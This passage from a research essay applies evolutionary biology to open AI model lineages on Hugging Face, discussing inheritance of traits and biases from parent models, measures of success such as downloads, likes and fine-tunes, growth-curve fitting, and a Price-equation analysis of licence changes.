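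This is odd, because a simple model of inheritance predicts the reverse. Suppose a record consists of yes-or-no features, and each feature flips independently with probability 0.1 in each child. Parent and child then agree on 90 percent of features. Two siblings agree on a feature if it flipped in neither or in both, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Siblings are less alike than parent and child because two sets of random changes separate them instead of one.

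If each feature flips with probability *μ* between parent and child, the two agree on a feature with probability 1 − *μ*, and siblings agree with probability 1 − 2*μ*(1 − *μ*). Siblings agree more often than parent and child only when *μ* is above one half. So for siblings to resemble each other more than their parent, most children must differ from the parent in the same way on some features. For example, if every child changes the same eight of its parent's 100 features and two more of its own, it agrees with its parent on 90 and with a typical sibling on about 96.

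#### Possible explanations

Laufer and colleagues attribute the result to fast, directed change, in which people who fine-tune a model tend to alter it in similar ways. They have separate evidence that changes have a typical direction. The task differs between parent and child in 23 percent of links, and 95 percent of these changes fit a single ordering of tasks. Directed change can make siblings more alike than parent and child only if *μ* is above one half. That could be true in some families despite the overall rate of 23 percent, if nearly every child in those families changes task and almost none does in many others. Testing this would require the rate of change within each family.

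Templates could also make model cards similar. About 30 percent of derivatives have a card with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found the phrase only among fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that training software writes the text. Two people who fine-tune a model with the same software can therefore end up with similar cards even if they changed the model's behaviour in different ways.

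The tags that name the parent may have an even more direct effect. Every fine-tune of a model has a tag with that model's identifier, and the model itself has no such tag. All children therefore differ from their parent in exactly the same way on this feature, so *μ* is 1. The identifier is also a rare term, so it gets a high weight. The parent's record includes its identifier as its name, which produces some overlap with its children, but the siblings share the whole tag. Laufer and colleagues don't mention removing these tags when they describe their method.

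The researchers found broadly the same patterns with two other similarity measures and with the text of model cards. This is a useful check on the choice of formula, but it does not rule out the problem, because cards also often name the parent and many follow a template. The researchers also note that all models from before March 2022 share a creation date, which may make them look more alike.

A few very large families also dominate the sibling comparison. The data include 191,072 fine-tunes but almost 120 million pairs of siblings, so the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings. Laufer and colleagues sampled families in proportion to the number of pairs in them. A parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs, as many as 124,750 parents with two children each. The sibling result therefore mainly describes the fine-tunes of very popular models, whose makers may often use the same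 software.

The parent tags alone might be enough to make siblings look more similar than parent-child pairs, though it's unclear by how much. A researcher could easily settle this by deleting all identifiers, dates and parent tags from the records and comparing the remaining features one at a time. Relatives would probably still be more similar than random pairs, because tags for a model's design and task often follow from its weights. But random pairs are an easy comparison, since they include image generators paired with language models. Pairs of unrelated models of the same kind and age would provide a stricter one.

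### Values that reward models inherit

Tags are a poor guide to what a model does, so some researchers have tested how behaviour passes from parent to child. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use these scores to train other models to give answers that people prefer. They usually make a reward model by fine-tuning an existing language model on human choices between pairs of answers.

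The researchers gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model ranked possible one-word answers. They used psychologists' word lists for two kinds of value: agency, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion, with words such as "love" and "friends". When the question asked for something good, models based on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than models based on Google's Gemma, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten top-scoring words for the Gemma models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. Those for the Llama models included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

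These ten models differ in size as well as base. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. The researchers therefore trained new reward models from a 3-billion-weight Llama and a 2-billion-weight Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training but did not close. With 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from other data, the gap shrank as the data increased, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preferences. A similar model based on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma model did, and it still differed from the others at the largest amount tested.

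The same difference exists in the parents. Before any reward training, agency words ranked higher in the Llama model than in the Gemma model, based on the probabilities each assigned to them. In all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, "Freedom" distinguished Llama and "Love" distinguished Gemma.

With only two parents, the regression slope is the difference between their children divided by the difference between the parents. The shrinking gap therefore suggests that heritability falls as fine-tuning data increase, so a high figure for hobbyists' light fine-tunes would not necessarily apply to a company's much longer training. The study does not give a slope directly, because it measures the parents by probabilities and the children by reward scores. Two or three parents would also be too few to represent the hub. But the data and settings were the same, so they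 can't explain why the children differed.

### Cognitive biases and swapped training data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated the parent's influence from that of the fine-tuning data by swapping the data between parents. The study used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two collections of instructions with sample answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, and T5's developers had used Flan. The researchers trained each base model on each collection three times, with different random seeds, which gave twelve models.

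They tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. In one test, the model chooses how much of a budget to allocate. In another version, it first answers whether it intends to allocate more than 74 percent. The difference between the two allocations gives a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a bias in the usual human direction.

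The averages for two of the biases show how the swap works. Belief bias here means judging a logically valid argument by how believable its conclusion is, and negativity bias means giving bad news more weight than good news.

| Base model | Belief bias, Tulu-2 | Belief bias, Flan | Negativity bias, Tulu-2 | Negativity bias, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.20 | 0.28 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

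Belief bias depends mainly on the base model and hardly changes with the fine-tuning data. Negativity bias varies mainly with the data, though the three runs for each combination of base model and data often differed widely. Itzhak and colleagues chose these base models partly because their official fine-tunes differed on belief bias, so belief bias is a favourable case for finding inheritance.

To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured how tightly the points clustered under different groupings. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 when points are much closer to their own group than to the other and near 0 when the groups overlap. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. The researchers therefore conclude that the base model had more influence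 than the data. But 0.104 is still low, since two models with the same base were only about 11 percent closer together than two with different bases. Much of the remaining variation came from chance. Three OLMo models that differed only in their random seed, for example, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on bias towards the status quo.

Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six public fine-tunes of Llama 2 and Mistral, and grouping by base again gave the higher score (0.096 against 0.014). This result is encouraging but weak, because there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so a perfect match with the bases would happen by chance one time in ten.

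The study also shows a problem with the regression. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 had belief-bias scores of 0.04 and −0.03, both too close to zero to count as biases. Their children's scores moved in opposite directions. Dividing the difference between the children by the difference between the parents gives a slope of about −4, which is meaningless as a share. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that appears only after fine-tuning. Alternatively, a base model may follow the test's instructions too poorly to show a bias. In both cases, siblings resemble each other in a trait that their parent does not visibly have. To measure the heritability of such a trait, a researcher would need to give every parent the same light fine-tuning before testing it, or compare parents and children that have both been fine-tuned.

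### A preference passed on through numbers

A trait can also pass from one model to another through training data, even when the data seem unrelated to it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed one such trait for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples to prefer owls, then asked it to continue thousands of number sequences. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except digits and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on the rest. That copy then produced numbers for the next one, and so on.

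Vo and colleagues ran three such chains and asked each model 20 questions about its choice of animal, three times each. The owl-trained models mentioned owls in every answer, their first students in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The original Qwen model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers. After the first step, each generation kept about 90 percent of the previous one's rate on average. Hintze likewise found that a child model trained on text sampled from a small Qwen model acquired only part of its parent's knowledge.

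The 90 percent figure measures persistence. All three chains started with models that mentioned owls every time, so there was no variation among the starting models to use in a regression. Vo and colleagues also ran a control chain that began without owl training, but only for two generations. They chose two of the three main chains because an unusually large share of the first model's output had passed the filter. Among eight owl-trained models that differed only in their random seeds, this share ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent, so other chains could have lost the preference much sooner.

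The result also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message. Qwen's default system prompt was present throughout the training. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the tenth-generation models did not mention owls in any of 180 answers, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction that owl training had produced. With the default prompt, this internal shift was 57.5 percent as large as in the owl-trained models. When the researchers added the tenth-generation models' shift to the activity of the original Qwen model, it mentioned owls in about 19 percent of answers, even without the system prompt. The shift from the control chain had no such effect. A behavioural test can therefore give a heritability of zero for a trait that is still present in the weights.

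Under the starting-weights rule, the hub would record all the models in these chains as siblings, because each began as a copy of the same Qwen model. A regression along the recorded links would compare one parent that has no preference for owls with many children that have it to differing degrees, and would not detect the transmission from teacher to student.

### Shared surroundings and related families

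Outside an experiment, parents and children can resemble each other because similar things happened to both. Let *b* be the true effect of the parent, and suppose that the fine-tuning data also raise or lower the child's refusal rate, with an effect *c*. The fitted slope will then be

*b* + *c* × Cov(parent, data) / Var(parent).

The extra term is zero if the choice of data is unrelated to the choice of parent. But people who want a model that refuses little may start from one that already refuses little and train it on data that reduce refusals further. If the true effect is 0.4 and the extra term is 0.3, the researcher will find a slope of 0.7 and overestimate the heritability. The researcher will also overestimate it when one uploader makes both the parent and the child with the same data, software and preferences.

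Related models also provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. Linguists and anthropologists call this Galton's problem: patterns in related groups "are not independent observations" (*Semantics drives analogical change in Germanic strong verb paradigms*, 2025). A thousand fine-tunes of one parent provide no information about the slope, because the parent has only one value for the trait. With two parents, the graph has in effect only two points. A common approximation divides the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each family and *ρ* is the correlation between its members. For ten families of 100 models with a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 models provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, so an analysis that treats them all as independent will greatly overstate its certainty.

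Pooling families can also distort the slope itself. Suppose one family has two parents that refuse 20 and 40 percent of requests, and all their children refuse 25 percent. Another has parents that refuse 60 and 80 percent, and all their children refuse 75 percent. The slope within each family is zero, because the children refuse at the same rate whichever parent they come from, but the slope across all four parents is 1.

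The usual remedy is a hierarchical model, which gives each family its own average and estimates the slope from differences within families. *Computational Typology* (2025) used one to test whether grammatical features of languages tend to occur together, and it fitted the data far better than a model that treated every language as independent. For AI models, a researcher should report both slopes. The difference between the two families in the example may come from their base models, which would make it real inheritance from an earlier ancestor, or from communities of users who prefer different training data. The hub's records alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

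In a swapping experiment, a researcher trains every parent on every set of data, so the choice of data no longer depends on the parent and the extra term in the formula disappears. The researcher also runs all the training with the same software, which removes differences between uploaders. This is the main advantage of Itzhak and colleagues' design, and of Christian and colleagues' decision to use identical preferences for each base.

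Swapping still leaves too few families. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and what they learned, and any of these could account for the difference between their children. Using more random seeds improves the estimate for each base model but does not increase the number of base models. A better experiment might take 40 parents with widely varying refusal rates from 20 families and fine-tune each on the same five datasets. The resulting 200 models would allow a regression with a separate average for each family, and many university laboratories could afford the training if it used small adapters.

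The slope from such an experiment could differ from the slope on the hub. The experimental slope measures how much of a trait the weights pass on, while the hub slope also includes people's tendency to choose data that suit the parent. If low-refusal models reliably attract developers who remove the remaining refusals, the trait will continue down the lineage even when the weights alone would not preserve it. The larger hub slope may therefore be the right one for predicting whether a trait will spread on the hub, as long as developers keep making the same choices.

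## Reproductive success: derivatives, downloads and likes

Inheritance preserves a trait within a lineage. For selection to make the trait more common, its carriers must also leave more descendants than other models do, so researchers need to measure each model's reproductive success. A hub's records provide four measures: the number of derivatives a model has, the number of those that have derivatives of their own, downloads, and likes. The first two correspond to an animal's offspring and its fertile offspring. Downloads roughly measure use, and likes roughly measure approval.

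Which model looks most successful can depend on the measure used. In Laufer and colleagues' 2025 snapshot, the image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most children, but the most downloaded model was Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection, which detects explicit images. A website can run a detector like this, without needing to alter it, on every picture its users upload.

### Offspring and fertile offspring

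The simplest measure of a model's reproductive success is its number of direct children. Biologists often prefer to count only the offspring that go on to breed, because sterile offspring, such as mules, produce no grandchildren. This distinction matters on a model hub because quantizations and adapters seldom have derivatives of their own.

IBM's Granite 3.1 had eighteen children, thirteen of them quantizations, and only two of the eighteen had children of their own. Suppose Granite does not support Portuguese, and an imaginary model that does has ten children, all fine-tunes, of which four have children. The model with Portuguese would have 44 percent fewer children than Granite, but twice as many that had children of their own. Two models are too few to show whether Portuguese matters, but the choice of which children to count could also reverse a trait's apparent effect across thousands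 of models if the trait attracts repackagers more than it attracts developers.

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 prominent open language models. They leave repackaged copies out of their counts of derivatives because, they explain, such copies are especially common for small, popular models and would inflate the figures. They also exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads. Their data still spike in June 2024, which they attribute mostly to spam.

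Counting only fine-tunes is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for counting fertile offspring, since three of Granite's five fine-tunes had no children either. Counting fertile offspring directly gives zero or a very small number for almost every model, because fewer than one in twenty derivatives have recorded derivatives, and a single upload can change the ranking. A model released last month has also had little time to acquire grandchildren, so researchers should compare models at the same age. Errors in the parent tags also matter more for the direct count, because they can make a fertile fine-tune appear childless.

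### How the hub counts downloads

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. Counting every file would greatly exaggerate the total, because a model's folder can contain dozens of them. The default query file is config.json, a short text file with the model's settings, though some software libraries specify others. Every request for a query file counts, including a HEAD request, which asks for information about a file without fetching it. A program that only checks whether a model has changed can therefore add to the download count without receiving any weights.

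The hub makes an exception for GGUF, a format popular for running models at home, and counts every file downloaded. If a repackager publishes ten versions of a model at different precisions in one folder, a user who copies the whole folder adds ten downloads, though Hugging Face notes that most people fetch only one version.

The resulting figures include repeated requests from the same user, according to *Publisher Analytics*, Hugging Face's guide for organisations that publish models. Organisations can buy detailed logs and remove the repeats themselves, but only for their own models. Outsiders who want a history of downloads have to record the public totals regularly, and these totals are sometimes unstable. In June 2026, a user reported in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that the all-time total for Qwen3.5-4B had fallen from 19.7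 million to 18.0 million in five days. The total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had fallen by 10 percent over the same period. Hugging Face's staff replied that they knew about the issue and were working on it.

### Why a download is not a birth

Unlike a birth, a download usually doesn't add a new member to the population on the hub. It copies an existing model to someone's computer, which may have downloaded the same model a hundred times before. One developer can also download a model once and publish fifty fine-tunes of it.

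Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, compared downloads with direct descendants for the 15,000 most popular models in October 2023, which accounted for about 99 percent of downloads. They found a weak positive relationship, with a slope of 0.15 on logarithmic scales. At that slope, ten times as many downloads corresponds to only about 1.4 times as many descendants (10 to the power 0.15).

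Downloads are an imperfect measure of use as well. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once and run it for all its customers, while automated tests can download a small model thousands of times. They estimate that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly because small models are cheaper to run and partly because developers load them in tests more often. If researchers use downloads to study selection on size, part of the advantage they find for small models will therefore come from testing.

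Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, allow a comparison with actual use. They cover the ten open models that process the most text each month. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, accounted for 27.2 percent of this use by January 2026 but did not have a comparable number of downloads. Meta's models had dropped out of the top ten by August 2025, yet developers continued to base about a tenth of new derivatives on them. Still, Lambert and Brand find that the available data on use generally show the same broad trends as downloads.

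In Lewontin's terms, downloads are closer to a measure of survival than of reproduction, since a model that nobody downloads has more or less stopped competing. A download arguably counts as reproduction because it makes an exact copy of the model, but copying a file adds no variation, and there is no record of what happens to the copies. Downloads are still more informative than derivatives about how many people encounter a trait, such as a readiness to refuse requests.

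### Cleaning the download history

*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses Hugging Face's internal records of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, which count at most one download per user per model per day. A server that fetches a model 500 times a day for a year therefore adds 365 downloads. The study excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which leaves about 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models and 97.6 percent of all downloads. It gives the total for these remaining models as 2.2 billion downloads, though its introduction gives 1.7 billion for the hub.

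Download counts can also overstate the use of old models, because some software continues to fetch them long after most people have stopped using them. The study's example is vLLM, a program for running language models. Its automated tests download OPT-125M, a small model that Meta released in 2022, despite "minimal actual usage". The researchers therefore counted a download in their main analysis only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Without this limit, old models such as BERT and CLIP remain prominent in the later years. With a six-month limit, the main trends are the same but sharper.

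These steps are sensible for studying which models people use, but they could mislead a study of reproductive success. The minimum of 200 downloads removes more than half of all models because they were unsuccessful. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 models with some trait pass the minimum, compared with 800 of 1,000 models without it. If the models that pass average the same number of downloads in both groups, a researcher who looks only at them will see no difference, even though the trait roughly halves success. The records also omit models that their owners later deleted or made private, many of which may have been unsuccessful too.

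The one-year limit leaves out later derivatives, and people keep building on some models long after their first year. Automated downloads also do not prove that a model has no derivatives. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) lists OPT-125M among the fifty models with the most fine-tunes.

For some analyses, the download study also credits each download to the model at the root of the family tree. If someone downloads a quantization of a fine-tune of Qwen, the credit goes to the original Qwen model. Where a model has several parents, the credit follows the first one listed. This makes a large difference because repackagers are so popular. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the repackager lmstudio-community had 16.4 percent of downloads, more than any other account, and DeepSeek had 9.6 percent. Crediting the root is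 useful for comparing whole families, but it cannot show which fine-tunes within a family do better, because all their downloads are credited to the same ancestor.

### Likes

A like is a user's public mark of approval. Likes accumulate over a model's lifetime, whereas the download count the hub normally displays covers only the past 30 days.

Most models have too few likes to compare. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started from the 2.67 million models on the hub in February 2026 and removed those less than six months old or smaller than 300 mebibytes. Of the 967,002 that remained, only 66,909 had at least two likes. For the other 93 percent, likes cannot distinguish a moderately successful model from a complete failure.

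Among the 66,909 models, the correlation between rank by likes and rank by downloads was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Some of the disagreement comes from comparing lifetime likes with one month of downloads, since a model that was famous in 2023 may keep its likes long after people stop using it.

Being a quantization looks like a serious disadvantage when success is measured by likes, but hardly any disadvantage when it is measured by downloads. Quantizations made up 14.7 percent of the most-liked tenth of models and 31.1 percent of the bottom four-fifths. When Wu and colleagues ranked the same models by downloads, the difference almost disappeared. They suggest that people download quantizations for convenience but give their likes to the original model. Consistent with this, flint-GGUF had far more downloads than flint, the text model it was converted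 from, but far fewer likes.

Likes may still reflect deliberate use by people better than downloads do. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) compared both with the number of Spaces, small applications hosted on the hub, that use each model. The correlation was 0.66 for likes and 0.29 for downloads. But the people who build Spaces are active members of the site and probably give many of the likes, so this result may not apply to companies that use models elsewhere. Neither count measures quality, and people can fake both.

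### A formula for growth

A total also depends on how long a model has been available. Bhandari and colleagues tried to separate a model's appeal from its age by fitting a curve to the number of fine-tunes over time. They adapted a formula that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers:

*c*(*t*) = *m*(e^(*λ*Φ((ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*)) − 1).

Here *c*(*t*) is the number of fine-tunes a model has *t* months after release. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In the citation formula, the constant *m* was 30, to reflect the number of references in a typical paper. Bhandari and colleagues set it to 1. Some levelling off is plausible, since Laufer and colleagues found S-shaped growth in the ten largest families on the hub.

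The rate of growth makes the formula easier to understand. Differentiating it gives

d*c*/d*t* = *λ*(*c* + *m*)*p*(*t*),

where *p*(*t*) is the rate at which the Φ term rises. New fine-tunes arrive faster when a model already has many, and more slowly as interest fades. The three fitted parameters control this process:

- *μ*, called immediacy, sets the timing. The Φ term reaches one half after e^*μ* months, or about 7.4 months if *μ* is 2.
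- *σ*, called longevity, sets how gradually the Φ term rises. A higher value spreads the growth over a longer period.
- *λ*, called relative fitness, sets the eventual total, which is *m*(e^*λ* − 1). With *m* = 1, the total is about 402 fine-tunes if *λ* is 6 and 1,096 if *λ* is 7.

Biologists calculate relative fitness by dividing an individual's reproductive success by that of a reference group, such as the population average. The *λ* in this formula, by contrast, comes from fitting a curve to one model's fine-tunes, with no data on its competitors. It summarises the model's past growth, so it would be circular to say that a model has many fine-tunes because its *λ* is high.

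The value is also hard to estimate before growth levels off. The two sets of parameters below give almost the same curve for the first year but very different totals.

| Parameters | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 6, *μ* = 2, *σ* = 1 | 2 | 11 | 60 | 402 |
| *λ* = 10, *μ* = 2.79, *σ* = 1.38 | 2 | 9 | 61 | 22,025 |

A researcher with a year of slightly irregular data could not tell which set was right, so *λ* could be meaningless even if the curve fit the data well.

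The published estimates suggest that this happened often. Bhandari and colleagues list parameters for the fifty models with the most fine-tunes. For ten of them, including Llama-3.1-8B, the fitting failed and returned a *λ* of 0.5, which would mean a total of less than one fine-tune. Ten others have values above 30,000. The highest, for OpenAI's speech recogniser whisper-large-v3, is about 528,000, which implies a total with more than 229,000 digits. Another eighteen have values that imply more fine-tunes than there are models of any kind on the hub today. The other twelve imply totals from about 9,000 to 1.3 million. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the extreme values to unusual patterns of growth and conclude that the formula works for most models. It may well describe most models' past growth, but these estimates give little reason to treat *λ* as a measure of fitness.

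They also used the formula to forecast downloads of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. From 20 days of download data, they predicted 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million on 23 May 2026, sixteen months after the release, so the forecast was more than 50 times too high even with an extra year of downloads. For comparison, the roughly 1,500 models that Lambert and Brand track had 339 million downloads between them in March 2025. DeepSeek-R1 had more downloads than any other model in its size class, but its early growth did not continue.

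Lambert and Brand use a simpler measure that requires no forecast. They divide a model's downloads a fixed number of days after release by the tenth-highest figure among models of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 20.3 after 180 days, or about twenty times the downloads of the tenth-placed model. MiniMax M2.1 scored 4.2 after a week but 0.8 after 90 days, another case in which early success did not predict later success. Researchers could calculate the same ratio from counts of fine-tunes, and it would be closer to the biologist's relative fitness than *λ* is.

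### Concentration and averages

Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.3 percent, accounted for 80 percent of fine-tunes. Downloads were even more concentrated, with 249 of 714,018 models receiving 80 percent of them.

Downloads are much less concentrated in the cleaned data in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, where 2,875 models account for only about half of the total. Part of the difference probably comes from removing repeated requests. Another part comes from the longer period, because the leading models change quickly. Jones and colleagues compared four lists of the 1,000 most downloaded models between 2022 and 2024, and 2,535 different models appeared on at least one of them. The equivalent figure for NPM, a large collection of JavaScript software, was 1,127.

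Such concentration makes averages misleading. Suppose the 4,121 base models have 100,000 fine-tunes between them. The mean is about 24, but the top 52 models average 1,538 and the others average 5.

It also makes comparisons between traits unreliable. Suppose half of the base models have a permissive licence and the licence has no effect on reproduction. The top 52 models will rarely split evenly between the two groups. If 30 of them have the permissive licence, the permissive group will have about 56,000 fine-tunes and the other about 44,000. The licence will appear to give a 28 percent advantage, and a split at least this uneven will occur by chance about one time in three. Yet a real advantage of only 10 percent can nearly double a trait's share of the population in ten generations.

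The inverse of the sum of squared shares roughly measures how much information such data contain. If the top 52 models split the 80 percent equally and the others split the rest equally, the sum is 0.0123 and its inverse is about 81. The 4,121 models therefore provide at most about as much information about average success as 81 equally successful ones would. The top models are also not independent, because five companies (Meta, Alibaba, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft) made 41 of the fifty models in the list by Bhandari and colleagues.

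The rate at which selection changes a population depends on the mean number of offspring, and the few models with thousands of fine-tunes produce most of the next generation. A researcher should therefore keep them in the calculation and give a suitably wide margin of error. Statisticians often remove extreme values or use medians or logarithms, which can help to show whether a trait makes a difference for a typical model but doesn't measure its effect on the mean. One way to estimate the margin of error is to repeat the analysis on many random samples of developers, keeping or leaving out all of a developer's models together. If the apparent advantage of a trait disappears whenever Alibaba is missing from the sample, the data are mainly evidence about Alibaba rather than about the trait.

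## Trait spread: separating selection from change in copying

A trait can spread through selection, because models that carry it have more derivatives than other models do, or through transmission bias, because people who make derivatives tend to change it in one direction. If the share of permissive licences on a hub rises from 40 to 52 percent, we can't tell from that figure alone which of these happened. In 1970 George Price published an equation that divides such a change into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission bias.

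### The Price equation

Suppose a researcher has records of a set of parents and all their children. Let *z* be a parent's trait value, *w* its number of children, and Δ*z* the average difference between its children's trait and its own. E means an average over parents, as does a bar over a letter. A parent with ten children affects the children's mean ten times as much as a parent with one, so

children's mean = E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) / *w̄*.

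Subtracting the parents' mean *z̄* gives the change between the generations:

Δ*z̄* = [E(*wz*) − *w̄z̄*] / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of *w* and *z*, so

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*.

The change in the mean trait is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term. The selection term is positive when parents with a high value of the trait have more children than other parents. The transmission term is the average difference in the trait between child and parent, across all children.

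Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, illustrates the equation with three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper handles all three, which lowers the quality of each by 0.05, and buys the best. The average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.85 in the basket. Selection contributes +0.40 and handling −0.05.

A researcher can turn a model's licence into a number by scoring it 1 if it is permissive and 0 if not. The mean score is then the share of permissive models. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* likewise treats the share of one type in a population as a special case of a trait. A trait with many categories usually needs a separate 0-or-1 score and a separate equation for each category, so the 162 licences on the hub would need 162 equations, and the changes in their shares would add up to zero. Mann derives a version of the equation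 that covers all the categories at once and argues that selection changes the whole distribution of types, which an average can hide. For example, a move from MIT to Apache 2.0 does not change the share of permissive licences, because both are permissive.

For a yes-or-no trait, the transmission term equals the number of children that gained the trait minus the number that lost it, divided by the number of children. A researcher can calculate it from parent–child links alone. The selection term also requires data on models without children, since they lower the average number of children for models with the same licence.

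Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation follows from definitions. It holds exactly for any complete set of records, but it predicts nothing by itself, because the covariance may change in the next generation. *The Value of Price* concludes that the equation describes evolutionary change without explaining it. That description is still useful for model hubs, because a researcher has to know whether selection occurred before asking what caused it.

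### Three routes from 40 to 52 percent

In a hypothetical example, four parents have permissive licences and six have restrictive ones. These ten parents have 50 children, an average of five each. The table shows three ways in which 26 of the children, or 52 percent, could have permissive licences.

| | Relabelling only | Selection only | Both, in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children per permissive parent | 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
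| Children per restrictive parent | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Restrictive parents' children relabelled as permissive | 6 of 30 | 0 of 24 | 12 of 36 |
| Children with permissive licences | 26 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Selection term | 0 | +12 points | −12 points |
| Transmission term | +12 points | 0 | +24 points |

With relabelling only, every parent has five children, so *w* does not vary and its covariance with the licence is zero. The permissive parents' 20 children all keep the permissive licence, and uploaders give a permissive licence to a fifth of the restrictive parents' 30 children. Six children gain the trait and none loses it, so the transmission term is 6/50, or 12 percentage points.

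When only selection acts, every child keeps its parent's licence, so the transmission term is zero. The four permissive parents have 26 children, so E(*wz*) is 26/10 = 2.6. Since *w̄z̄* is 5 × 0.4 = 2, the covariance is 0.6, and dividing it by the mean of five children per parent gives 0.12.

In the last column, developers prefer to build on the restrictive models but relabel a third of the resulting models as permissive. Permissive licences therefore spread even though the models that carry them have fewer children. Nettle (2020) simulated a similar conflict with songs in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*. In each of 20 generations, 1,000 singers learned from five singers in the previous one. Songs became simpler at almost the same rate in three versions of the simulation. Learners preferred teachers with simple songs in the first version. In the second, they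 chose teachers at random but forgot some of the details, and in the third, they preferred teachers with complex songs but forgot even more. A steady trend towards simple songs therefore doesn't prove that learners preferred them.

If the hub began to copy each parent's licence to its children automatically, the share of permissive licences would stop rising with relabelling only, continue to rise with selection only, and start to fall with the two in opposition. Without this change, and if the rates in the table stayed constant, the share would eventually approach 100 percent on the first two routes but level off at 80 percent on the third.

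The boundary between the selection and transmission terms is partly a convention. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* uses the covariance between a parent's reproductive success and its children's trait for selection, and the plain average of Δ*z* over parents for transmission. In the last column of the table, this gives −8 points for selection and +20 for transmission, with the same total. When children's traits vary linearly with their parents', this version's selection term is the original one multiplied by the regression slope used to estimate heritability, here two thirds, so it counts only the part of selection that reaches the next generation. Researchers can use either version but should report which.

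Biologists can often leave out the transmission term. Nettle explains that it is usually near zero in biology because DNA is copied faithfully and mutation is random, whereas people who learn from others tend to alter what they learn in consistent ways. Some studies of online communities also simplify the term. Ren and He (2023), in *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems*, studied 910 Wikipedia articles about aquarium fish over 163 weeks and kept only the selection term, partly because digital copying is accurate. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* keeps both terms but treats the transmission term as random change. Neither simplification suits a model hub, because although computers copy weights without error, uploaders write the tags, and many of their changes go in the same direction.

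### Changes of licence

The licence changed in 14.98 percent of the 320,065 links that Laufer and colleagues examined. To see whether the changes had a direction, they took the 20 most common licences and counted the changes each way between each pair. One direction predominated in 140 pairs. They then searched for the order of the 20 licences that matched the most of these directions. The best order matched 132, and 84 percent of the individual changes followed it.

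The order starts with the licences for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers classify seven of the first eight licences as commercial or otherwise restrictive, and none of the last eight as commercial. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model has a different licence, that licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the agreement, and forbids some uses, such as sexual chatbots. Apache 2.0 and MIT contain neither of these terms, so the child's label may show fewer restrictions than the parent's licence imposes.

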